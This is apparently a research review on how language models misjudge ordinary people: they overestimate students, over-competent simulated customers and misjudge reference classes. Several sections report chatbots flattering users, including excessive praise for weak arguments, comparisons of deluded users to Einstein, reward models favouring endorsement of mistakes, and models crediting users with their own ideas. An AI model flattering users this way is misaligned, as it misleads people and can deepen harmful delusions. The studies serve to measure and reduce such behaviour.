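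Models' failure to imitate ordinary people is clearest on children's reading tests. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken compared real fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, with six models told to act like one. The children answered 68.7% of questions correctly, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score.

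A model that fails to imitate a weak student may still estimate the average student's ability accurately. A teacher may know that 40% of her class will get a question wrong and still be unable to write a convincing wrong answer herself. Similarly, a model could correctly estimate that fifth-graders score 69%, then score 97% itself when told to answer like a fifth-grader. To measure that estimate, an experimenter has to ask the model how many fifth-graders would succeed.

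In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on 631 maths questions from a national assessment of American pupils aged roughly nine to eighteen. They asked ten open-weight models to estimate the percentage of pupils who would answer each question correctly. The correlations between the estimates and the real percentages were close to zero, ranging from −0.14 to 0.14. GPT-4o did little better.

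They then had the models play classes of up to 300 pupils, using the assessment's descriptions of four skill levels, and counted how many simulated pupils got each question right. These counts correlated with the real percentages at about 0.4 to 0.8. So here the models imitated pupils better than they estimated pupils' results. The detailed descriptions of each level may explain why role-play worked better than it had for Li and colleagues, though the questions and most of the models were also different.

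The simulated pupils still often made different mistakes from real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched real pupils' most common wrong answer on only 31–47% of questions. On a question with four options, picking one of the three wrong answers at random would match about a third of the time.

The most direct evidence of overestimation comes from Borchers and colleagues, who used recordings of ten American students, nearly all undergraduates, thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The students got about 36% of the 630 recorded steps right. Based on what a student had just said, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance of getting the next step right at 69% on average. When the prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average estimate rose to 83%, although the added evidence of a student's struggles might be expected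 to lower it.

When Borchers and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no instead of a probability, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 42% of steps without the additional information and 56% with it. It overestimated students in both formats, but without the additional information, the yes-or-no format reduced the overestimate from 33 percentage points to 6. A model that outputs "69%" may therefore be bad at expressing a probability as well as too optimistic about students.

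GPT-4.1 also wrote what a novice might say next. After a student had said only "Two atoms", it wrote a full, orderly solution. The students' own remarks wandered much more from one step to the next than the model's did.

### Customers who have their order number ready

Developers often test customer-service agents on user simulators, models that play the customer. If the simulated customers are more competent than real ones, an agent can look better than it is. To measure this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 airline and shopping tasks with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2 (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*).

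The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, perhaps partly because the simulators volunteered more information. A typical simulated customer gives her full name, email address, order number and order date at once, while a real one might say she needs help with a return under "Sarah". Simulators were also wordier, more polite and less ready to call a policy ridiculous. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%.

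Giving complete information in a sensible order is a skill, so these simulators were in effect more competent than real customers. But they weren't more confident in every way, since GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. The results also don't show what any simulator would estimate about real customers. The four models trained to simulate people produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complex instructions rather than to realism.

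The human figure has limits too. The participants were paid volunteers playing a customer from written instructions, and may have cared less than someone with a real flight to change. The benchmark also measures success by whether the final database matches an expected state, but people judged 70.6% of the attempts it marked as failures to be successes.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) compares real and simulated users' replies after an assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. The real replies come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, rather than from people role-playing as users. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

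Luna's replies depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model. After the assistant agreed with the user, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 58.1% when it was incorrect. Real users did so 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails.

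Other models came closer to real users in how much the assistant's disagreement affected them. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed back 8 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, compared with 12 points for real users. In a smaller sample of about 200 conversations, the difference was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for Claude Opus 5.5, and Huang considers both close to the human figure. But overall, all three models pushed back more than twice as often as real users.

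GPT-6.1 Sol, which is from the same family as Luna, judged which positions were correct, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect according to the information in those models. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 challenges, Luna still reacted more strongly to correctness than people did, but people reacted to it somewhat more than they had under Sol's judgments.

### Skilled authors, later training or the model's own ability?

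Borchers and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's overly tidy portrayal of novices to its training data, because textbooks and worked solutions leave out frustration and forgotten steps, but they didn't test this explanation. An experimenter could test it by training two base models on the same subjects, one with much more work by beginners. If both solved the problems equally well but the one with more beginners' work predicted lower success rates for students, the overestimates would likely come from training data written mostly by skilled authors. The models must be equally able, because training on wrong answers might simply make a model worse at chemistry.

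Post-training better explains the customers' behavior. Developers train assistants to be polite, complete and cooperative, and an assistant that plays a customer may keep those habits. It is also hard to attribute the differences between Luna and Sol to the corpus, since both come from OpenAI and presumably learned from much the same public text. A better test would give a post-trained model and its base version the same worked examples and have both estimate the same students' success. If only the post-trained model overestimated, that would point to post-training. The studies here don't make that comparison. All ten of Acquaye's models, for instance, had already been trained to follow instructions. Base models did predict people better in bargaining games, but that doesn't show whether they would overestimate a chemistry student.

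The evidence that a model's own ability affects how well it simulates people is suggestive but inconsistent. Acquaye and colleagues found that Gemma models, which were mostly weaker at maths, generally simulated pupils better than stronger Llama and Qwen models. But Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B solved about the same share of the questions (83% and 81%), while their simulated classes' results on the middle age group's questions correlated with real results at 0.72 and 0.44 respectively. Qwen3 4B solved 93% and still simulated pupils better than the small Llama, with a correlation of 0.58, so these families clearly differ in something other than mathematical ability.

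Research on reading provides cleaner evidence that greater ability can make a model a worse match for people. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use models' next-word probabilities to predict reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies in which models matched human readers more closely as they improved, but only up to a point, after which further improvement made the match worse. For example, a large model expects the word "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace, but many readers don't know he was born there. Training on less text improves the match, and so does limiting a model's access to earlier words in a passage. The mismatch arises in next-word prediction itself, so it doesn't depend on training a model to be a helpful assistant. It does depend partly on the corpus, which is the source of the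 model's knowledge. However, a model that correctly predicts an author's words doesn't necessarily overestimate how well an ordinary reader could predict them.

Huang tried to limit Luna's knowledge by instructing it to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3% when the assistant endorsed a mistaken view, but barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%, when the assistant wrongly challenged the user. Huang points out that both rates should have fallen if knowledge were the whole problem, and that the improvement may only show that Luna followed the instruction about agreement.

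A simpler experiment could isolate the effect of knowing the answer. Researchers would give a model questions it can't solve and ask what percentage of students would solve each one, showing the correct answer in half the cases. The corpus and post-training are the same in both halves, so if the estimates are higher when the answer is shown, knowledge alone is distorting the model's estimates of what other people can do. Li and colleagues showed their models the answer every time they asked for an estimate, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the answer itself.

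## When a model calls a user rare or remarkable, what is it comparing the user with?

Chatbots often tell people that an ordinary remark sets them apart. This is surprising if models overestimate what students can do, because most users should then fall short of what the models expect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, told a supposed therapist that a shallow answer was one "most people would not arrive at naturally". Whether that is true depends on who "most people" are.

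### Which people are "most people"?

A reference class is the group with which one compares a person, and someone who is rare in one class can be typical in another. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything belongs to indefinitely many classes. The worried employee is an adult, an office worker, a chatbot user and someone who has just confided in a chatbot. Nothing about her determines which of these groups is the right one, and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

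Suppose a user tells a model about a worry she has at work. With invented numbers, say that 2% of web pages about working life mention the worry, 20% of chatbot users who discuss their jobs bring it up, and 60% of employees have had it in the past year. She looks unusual by the first figure and typical by the last. She presumably wants to know how she compares with her colleagues, so the 60% is what matters to her. If a novelist asks whether a plot is original, the right comparison is with published novels, and a pretraining corpus is an excellent guide to those. A model is more likely to mislead when it uses how often something appears on web pages to answer a question about how common it is among people.

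The chatbot complimented the employee by saying that few people are self-aware enough to notice such a worry. But it is hard to worry about something without noticing, so nearly everyone who has the worry has noticed it, though few mention it.

The therapist was explaining why it is moral to be a physician, so the natural comparison is with people who have faced the same question. Most people have never written about it because nobody has asked them to, so the therapist's answer could be rare in print and still be what most of them would say.

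A long conversation can also make any user look rare, because few people match a detailed description. If 14 independent yes-or-no facts about a user are each true of half the population, only one person in 16,384 shares all 14, or about 300 people in five million. ChatGPT gave a similar figure when it told the forum user that they were one of a few hundred among millions. That may have been correct, but it would have been equally correct for anyone else who had told ChatGPT as much about themselves.

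### What a model can tell about the user

A model needs information about the user to compare them with a narrower group than "people", and people's writing reveals a lot about them. For *Language Models Model Us*, posted online in 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, an average of 300 words from people's dating profiles. It correctly inferred whether the writer had been to college 79% of the time, compared with 56% for a baseline that used only the proportions in the population. It correctly inferred gender 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

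GPT-3.5 scored 67% on sexual orientation, well below the baseline of 93%. Most of the writers were straight, so it must have mistaken many straight people for gay or bisexual. This looks like base-rate neglect, and a model that judged thoughtfulness the same way would call many ordinary people remarkable.

More recent systems combine clues from many posts, such as mentions of part-time work, rent and university deadlines. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems, all based on GPT-4o, on eight traits that included education, income and occupation. Each was right 87–89% of the time overall, but the posts were synthetic and the scoring accepted near matches, such as an age range that contained the right age. On real comments from 208 Reddit users, the paper's own system got age right 80.8% of the time and sex 88.5%.

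In these experiments, the model was asked to guess users' traits. It is less clear whether an assistant keeps track of such traits when nobody asks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines an influential experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes had recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 with 94–98% accuracy. But a classifier that used only short fragments of the users' wording, with no language model, did about as well, reaching 97% for education against the probe's 96%. A language model had written the conversations to display each trait, so the wording revealed the trait. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that Llama 2 had formed a picture of its user, though it doesn't rule one out.

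### Measuring excessive praise

Even a model that correctly infers who a user is may not adjust its praise accordingly. In June 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues published a way to measure sycophantic praise, which they define as praise greater than the user's contribution warrants, given what one could expect of that user. For example, a five-year-old deserves some praise for solving a simple sum and an engineer doesn't, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 congratulated an engineer for solving one.

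Their measure starts with the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the ability one would expect of the user, *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The praise that the user deserves is

*W* = *α* × σ(*β*₀ + *β*₁(*V* − *E*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the constants *α*, *β*₀ and *β*₁ to fit human judgements. If *P* is the praise the model actually gave, the excess is

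*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*).

They calculate this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then add the three with different weights.

This example uses a single kind of praise, a contribution of quality 0.5, and the invented constants *α* = 2, *β*₀ = −1 and *β*₁ = 5. If we expected 0.7 from the user, the deserved praise is 2σ(−2), or about 0.24. If we expected only 0.3, it is 2σ(0), or 1. Praise of 0.6 would be 0.36 too high for the more able user but too low for the less able one.

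The test consisted of 13,200 exchanges in which a persona made a contribution of known quality. The exchanges covered school arithmetic, chemistry, economics, moal reasoning, and philosophical and corporate statements that sound profound but mean little. Some personas said who they were, such as a maths professor, while others implied it, for instance by asking for help with a group theory syllabus. In arithmetic, chemistry and economics, other personas had a track record, such as having answered a quarter of the earlier questions correctly.

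Two of the authors judged whether each of 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise. They agreed at 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two veteran schoolteachers who had never seen the measure agreed less with each other (0.58) and with the authors (0.45), so people differ about how much praise is too much. On replies set aside for testing, the measure ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one 92% of the time by the authors' judgements and 84% by the teachers'. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.4 to judge, it ranked the excessive reply higher 70% of the time by either standard.

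By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude's rate was 0.3% in chemistry and 41.9% in moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%. The authors' own judgements show a smaller but still large contrast for Claude, with 5.7% in chemistry and 29.6% in moral reasoning.

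The therapist's argument, given in the moral reasoning test, was essentially that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude called it strong, nuanced and unusual. Compliments like this, on a user's insight (sophistication, originality or depth), were the most common. All four models gave them more often than praise for achievement or ability. Praise for insight appeared in 19.5–44.0% of replies and was excessive in 17.2–43.0% of all replies. Praise for achievement was excessive in only 4.2–5.0%.

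A model, GPT-5.4, also supplied the expected abilities by predicting each persona's score from a description of the persona and four sample questions. When it had to rely on conversational hints, its predictions correlated at only 0.65 with the abilities that the researchers had assigned by hand. Vennemeyer and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4's figures because models praised the resulting groups of personas much as they praised personas with a known track record. But this check doesn't test the figures against how well real therapists reason about morality.

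If GPT-5.4 overestimates people, as the exam and tutoring experiments suggest models may, then *E* is too high and the measure might show excess where there is none. If GPT-5.4 overestimated everyone by the same amount, a higher *β*₀ would cancel the error exactly, and fitting the formula to human judgements would produce that higher value. But if it overestimated therapists more than engineers, no single value of *β*₀ would correct the error for both groups.

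### Praise that hardly depends on the user

In arithmetic, chemistry and economics, Claude praised the least able personas in 67.7% of replies and the most able in about 51%, so its praise depended partly on the persona. GPT-5.4's rate varied little with ability, from 55.4% to 60.0%. In the moral and pseudo-profound tests, each model praised all the personas at similar rates.

Models also varied their praise too little with how much the user deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's exchanges into ten groups by deserved praise. From the lowest group to the highest, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. GPT-5.4 therefore gave too much praise to users who deserved almost none and too little to those who had done far better than expected.

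Models may have misjudged the users or the contributions, or judged them correctly but failed to use the result. *SimpleToM* found a similar failure, in which models could identify what a character knew but didn't use that information. Either way, "most people" in a compliment probably seldom reflects a careful comparison and may be little more than a stock phrase. Sentences about what most people never realise are common in self-help books and advertisements, and a model could learn the phrase from them without estimating anything.

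### The Einstein comparison

The most extreme compliments come from conversations with people who suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people. They used Gemini 3 Flash to label the messages, and it marked 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing historical, cosmic or spiritual importance to the user or the user's ideas. One user came to believe they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

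Many of the 19 belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The figure therefore doesn't show how often chatbots inflate other users' importance. It also mainly reflects GPT-4o, which accounted for 81.0% of the chats where the researchers could identify the chatbot. GPT-5 accounted for another 11.8%.

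The 37.5% may be far too high even for these conversations. Gemini agreed moderately with the majority of three human raters across all 28 labels (kappa 0.57), but much less on grand significance (0.24). In a check of 20 messages, Gemini applied this label to 13, and the human majority confirmed four. If the same proportion were correct throughout, the true share would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few to support a correction. The human raters also hardly agreed with one another about this label (0.17), so their majority is a weak standard for judging Gemini's errors.

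Reporting bias could contribute to such comparisons. Many amateurs develop revolutionary theories of physics, and nearly all the theories are wrong, but people write books about Einstein, the patent clerk who was right. A model that learned from those books could overestimate how often an unknown person with a grand theory is right. The chat logs can't show whether this happened, because a chatbot that had learned to please its users would make the same comparison.

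### Why would a model that expects so much be so easily impressed?

A model that overestimates people sets *E* too high, which should lower its praise. If such a model still overpraises, its praise may not depend on a comparison, its overestimate may not extend to the qualities it praises, or it may overrate the contribution itself.

A model might praise users because people like approval, without comparing them with anyone. The best evidence concerns social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions, views or self-image. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, which reports on the version later published in Science, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This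 figure covers general advice and Reddit posts, including 2,000 posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

The researchers also tested how users react, in experiments with more than 2,400 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more likely to use it again. A developer who trains on ratings like these will unintentionally reward affirmation.

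Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examined the next step, in which reward models trained on people's preferences score an assistant's replies. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made endorsement more common on the questions where endorsements had the higher average score, and less common on the rest. Training on human preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

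They also proved a general result. When training changes a model only slightly, the change in how often it does something is approximately

*k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward when it does − average reward when it doesn't),

where *p* is how often it did so before and *k* is the strength of the training. This applies to praise as much as to agreement, and it contains no estimate of what other people are like. If raters prefer replies that call the user unusually thoughtful, such replies will become more common even in a model that knows the user is typical.

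However, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured only agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that agreement and praise arise from separate mechanisms inside models, so reward models might favour one and not the other.

A more direct clue comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, which added "What do you think?" to the user's contribution in half of the exchanges. With the question added, the share of replies with excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4, from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek. (The two figures for GPT-5.4 average about 11%, which doesn't fit its overall rate of 15.1%, so one of the three is probably a misprint.) The question can't change how many other people would have said the same thing, but it invites an opinion, which gives a model more opportunity to voice a mistaken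 estimate it already had. However, when users asked, Claude praised them slightly less often overall but excessively more often, which looks more like an attempt to please.

### Reassurance learned from human conversation

Models could also learn to please from the pretraining corpus. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. When the questions were about personal dilemmas, the most common pair of words in the answers was "seeking validation". The answers for a sample of ordinary chatbot use were mostly about creative writing.

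To test whether such assumptions affect replies, the researchers found directions in Llama's internal activity associated with each assumption and shifted the activity along them. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted validation made the replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The researchers acknowledge that the directions might capture related features of language instead of an assumption about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* raises much the same doubt about probes.

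Cheng, Sieh and colleagues trace the assumption to conversations between people, in which someone who asks "Did I mess up?" often hopes to hear "no". When annotators read questions written to hint at a wish for reassurance, they answered 94% of the time that the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement from another person. Annotators who imagined putting the same questions to an AI answered only 58% of the time that they would expect this. The first group was asked what the writer was seeking and the second what they themselves would expect, so the wording may account for part of the gap. In a separate test, annotators who judged what the author of a message wanted thought people wanted more information and practical help from an AI than from another person.

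On this account, a model praises the employee's self-awareness much as a friend would, because its training text contains many examples of friends talking this way. The model could therefore praise her without being wrong about how common her worry is. But all the models in the study had been through post-training, and the researchers didn't vary the training text, so they can't say how much of this praise comes from human conversation.

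### Does reflection look rare because few people publish it?

Perhaps models overestimate people in some respects and underestimate them in others. The overestimates in the exam and tutoring experiments concern getting things right, whereas most private reflection never reaches the corpus. The same model could estimate that anyone can solve a chemistry problem and that hardly anyone lies awake wondering whether they were unkind to a friend. It would then be more likely to call a user remarkable for confessing that worry than for solving the problem, which would resolve the puzzle.

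The contrast between chemistry and moral reasoning fits this idea, but it has a simpler explanation. A model can call a moral argument nuanced and nobody can prove otherwise, but a chemistry answer is right or wrong, which limits how much the model can praise it.

The details of the moral test also count against the idea. Philosophers, judges and columnists have published a great deal of moral reasoning, most of it better than the therapist's. A model that compared the therapist's answer with published arguments should have rated it weak. Gaps in the corpus would explain why a model calls a thought rare when people usually keep it to themselves, but not why it praises a weak moral argument when so many better ones are published.

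Praise for the pseudo-profound statements is even harder to explain this way. Claude praised "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" for its poetic, contemplative quality. That sentence may well be rare in any corpus, but not because millions of people think it without saying it. The authors judged the praise excessive in about a quarter of each model's replies to such statements, for both GPT-5.4 and Claude.

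The explanation for the employee could still hold. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested sums, arguments and slogans, so their results don't show how a model responds to private worries, the kind of thought most underreported in text. Both causes could operate together in her case. If a model underestimated how many people share her worry, it could offer her a compliment that seemed sincere, and post-training would have made it more likely to do so.

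A direct test would be to ask the same model two questions in separate conversations. In one, a user gives the therapist's answer and asks for an opinion. In the other, the experimenter asks what percentage of people would give that answer if asked, and compares the estimate with a real survey. Suppose the survey finds 60%. If the model also estimates 60% but tells the user that most people wouldn't have thought of it, the remark doesn't come from a wrong estimate of how common the answer is. If the model estimates 5%, it greatly underestimates how common the answer is, and asking the base model the second question, with a few worked examples, would help show whether post-training caused the error.

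### Giving users credit for the model's ideas

The remaining possibility is that models overrate what users contribute. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026), an essay written largely by Claude at its human author's direction, proposes that this happens through "attribution laundering". A user types something vague, and the model turns it into a clear idea and credits the user with it. For example, the model might reply to a muddled message by saying that the user is touching on an important tension, then describe a tension the user never had in mind. In the formula, *V* is too high because the model is rating its own improved version of what the user wrote.

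This would allow a model to overestimate people and overpraise users at the same time. It could also explain the reaction to the jumbled universe, where Claude called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" genuinely interesting although Claude itself had found it. The essay offers arguments but no data, and it attributes the habit to raters who prefer the flattering version, so post-training may again be the underlying cause. An experimenter could check by having a model score a user's contribution before and after writing its reply. If the score rises, the model is probably crediting the user with its own work.

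### When an ordinary worry looks like a symptom

The wrong reference class can also make a common trouble look like an illness. Nearly everyone has an unwanted intrusive thought within three months, but people who write about such thoughts often do so in clinical guides or in forums for a particular condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of adults have a disorder, and that 90% of them, and 30% of everyone else, would describe a passing thought about a balcony in the same words. Of the adults who use those words,

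0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%

have the disorder. In a forum where half the members have it, the figure is 75%. A model that learned from the forum how to interpret those words, and then applied the lesson to chatbot users in general, would usually be wrong when it suspected the disorder.

Keough's simulated Americans were far more depressed than real ones, which suggests that models can get such proportions wrong. But a model that gives imaginary people too many symptoms won't necessarily treat a real user as ill. A better test would use the obsessions that Rachman and de Silva collected from patients and other people. An experimenter could send them to a chatbot one at a time, as messages from ordinary users, and count how often it wrongly suggests a disorder.

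## What data or training would give models a truer picture?

A developer who wanted a model to recognise the employee's worry as common could start with existing text, loosening filters to keep more confessional posts and giving more weight to reports of thoughts that seldom appear in the corpus. But nobody knows how much weight each private thought would need, and reweighting cannot recover thoughts that nobody wrote down. The other remedies need new data or better use of what a model has already learned.

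### What people tell chatbots

Many people type things to a chatbot that they would never post, so chat logs could supply some of what is missing from public text. Developers already have plenty of these logs, and consumer ChatGPT conversations are used for training unless the user switches this off, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). The conversations in WildChat come from people who agreed to publication in return for free use of a chatbot, and the first million date from April 2023 to May 2024.

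Most of what people ask chatbots is practical. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a million consumer messages a month, which a language model had sorted by topic. In September 2026, 28.1% of the messages were requests for practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring or fitness tips, and 21.4% were for help with writing. Anthropic used Clio, a 2024 tool that summarises and groups conversations so that analysts need not read them, and found that coding was the largest use of Claude. A later Anthropic study found that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations.

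Estimates of how often people raise personal matters depend heavily on the definition. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to the United Nations University. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, cites a New York Times report that about 15% of conversations sought life advice. Nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Use may have changed between the two estimates, but the earlier study also counted individual messages rather than conversations, and it might have put advice about a difficult manager under another heading.

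Chat logs that link conversations to users would help models learn how common a worry is. Without that link, researchers can count the conversations that mention a worry but can't tell whether they came from half the users or from a few who raised it repeatedly. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a panel of 73,852 Americans who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other subject, but 49% of the people raised it at least once as a main or secondary subject. Its share peaked at about one conversation in eight around five and six in the morning. By a broader count, 22% of conversations were about health, and a fifth of those, or about 4% of the total, were about emotional support.

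### Why chat logs are also selected

Chat logs skip the step of publication but add others:

frequency in the logs ∝ frequency in life × P(person uses a chatbot) × P(person brings it up) × P(person lets the developer keep it)

Chatbot logs can give a model a badly distorted picture of human interests. Only 49% of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Heavy users can also dominate a log, as they dominate Twitter. InternetUA's *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of more than 500,000 conversations with an older version of ChatGPT. Over a third of the conversations involved writing fiction, and a group of "superusers", put at 2%, produced more than 80% of that fiction. One had spent months requesting stories about pregnant characters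 from a single video game.

People also usually want something from a chatbot. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) classifies a message as "expressing" if the user shares views or feelings without seeking information or action. OpenAI's 2025 study estimated that about 11% of messages were of this kind. Someone who notices that a cloud looks like a shoe has little reason to tell ChatGPT or post about it. Chat logs, like advice forums, could therefore make people look more troubled than they are.

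Chatbot logs will also lack some of the secrets missing from the public web, because some people fear exposure there too. In interviews and survey answers quoted in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ people found a chatbot more private than a person, but others withheld their identity or medical details. One feared that the chatbot might be "somehow hooked up to the government".

### Consent

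Some users who confide in ChatGPT don't expect anyone to read what they write, and some even ask it to keep the contents to itself. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, including some of these, and rate possible replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first filters the text for personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 court ruling that, in the European Union, the company that collects the data must inform users.

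Deleting names only partly protects privacy, since philosophybear's experiments suggest that style alone can often narrow down who wrote a text. Users also can't consent for the people they mention. If an employee describes her manager's divorce to explain why the office is tense, the manager hasn't agreed to share that information. Some participants in *I had nobody to turn to* raised this problem when discussing relationship advice.

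Letting people withhold their chats can make the data less representative. OpenAI's published figures leave out everyone who opted out of training or deleted their account. That respects their choice, but they may well have the most to hide. Developers could instead pay a random sample of users to share their chats. They could also ask those who refuse a few questions, to see how they differ. This would be slow and expensive, and would still miss everyone who doesn't use a chatbot.

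### Recording talk and sampling thoughts

People say far more than they write down, so recordings of everyday conversation would fill some of the gaps in written text. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, Schneier and Palmer mention a startup that offers to pay people to record their phone calls for AI training. They call this a niche idea and expect massive privacy concerns if anyone tries it at scale. One such app, Neon, went offline in September 2025 after TechCrunch journalists found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts.

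It is feasible to collect a large amount of speech. At 16,000 words a day each, 10,000 volunteers who recorded all their speech for a year would produce 58 billion words. That is more than all the speech Myntti and colleagues found in their collection of web text, though well under 1% of the corpus behind Beam. The volunteers would also record everyone they spoke to, and would presumably turn the recorder off before saying some things.

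Even complete recordings would miss what people think but don't say. Experience sampling is the only remedy here that tries to capture it, and no well-known language model has been trained on such data. If 10,000 people each gave six samples a day for four days, at 50 words a sample, that would make 12 million words, about the size of the Spoken BNC2014. This is far too little to change the proportions in a pretraining corpus, but enough to fine-tune or test a model. Collecting it with Hurlburt's method would require 40,000 interviews. Phone prompts would cost much less, but the participants wouldn't be trained to describe their experience, and the model would learn their mistakes.

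### Learning from what people do

Psychology experiments avoid most of these steps because the experimenter records every choice, however dull. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues used such records to train Centaur, which they described in *Nature* in 2025. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose, which gave them over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. The training minimised

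−log p(participant's choice | instructions and everything so far)

and ignored the model's predictions for the rest of the text, so Centaur learned to predict people rather than experimenters.

Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, such as from spaceships to magic carpets. So developers can correct a model's picture of how people behave in gambles and simple games by training it on choices people made.

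Critics doubt that Centaur imitates human thinking more generally. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University removed the task instructions, and Centaur still predicted many choices well, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the earlier answers. These results don't refute its predictions on familiar tasks, but they make it risky to assume that the correction extends beyond the experiments it was trained on. Those experiments recorded choices and other responses in artificial tasks, and contain little about people's everyday worries.

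### Typos, short replies and second thoughts

Models that play customers tend to give too much information too neatly. Chen, Pan and colleagues tried to correct this in *TRACER* (September 2026), using 8,040 real conversations between customers and merchants' automated service agents on a mobile app. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the customers' replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored each reply for intent, from 0 for a customer who leaves to 5 for one who hands over contact details.

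Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model played the customer against a fixed assistant and earned

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × outcome + 0.3 × path.

The format term checks the layout of the output. The outcome term is 1 if the simulated customer ends on the same intent score as the real one, and 0 otherwise. The path term is

exp(−(*D* + *L*) / *T*),

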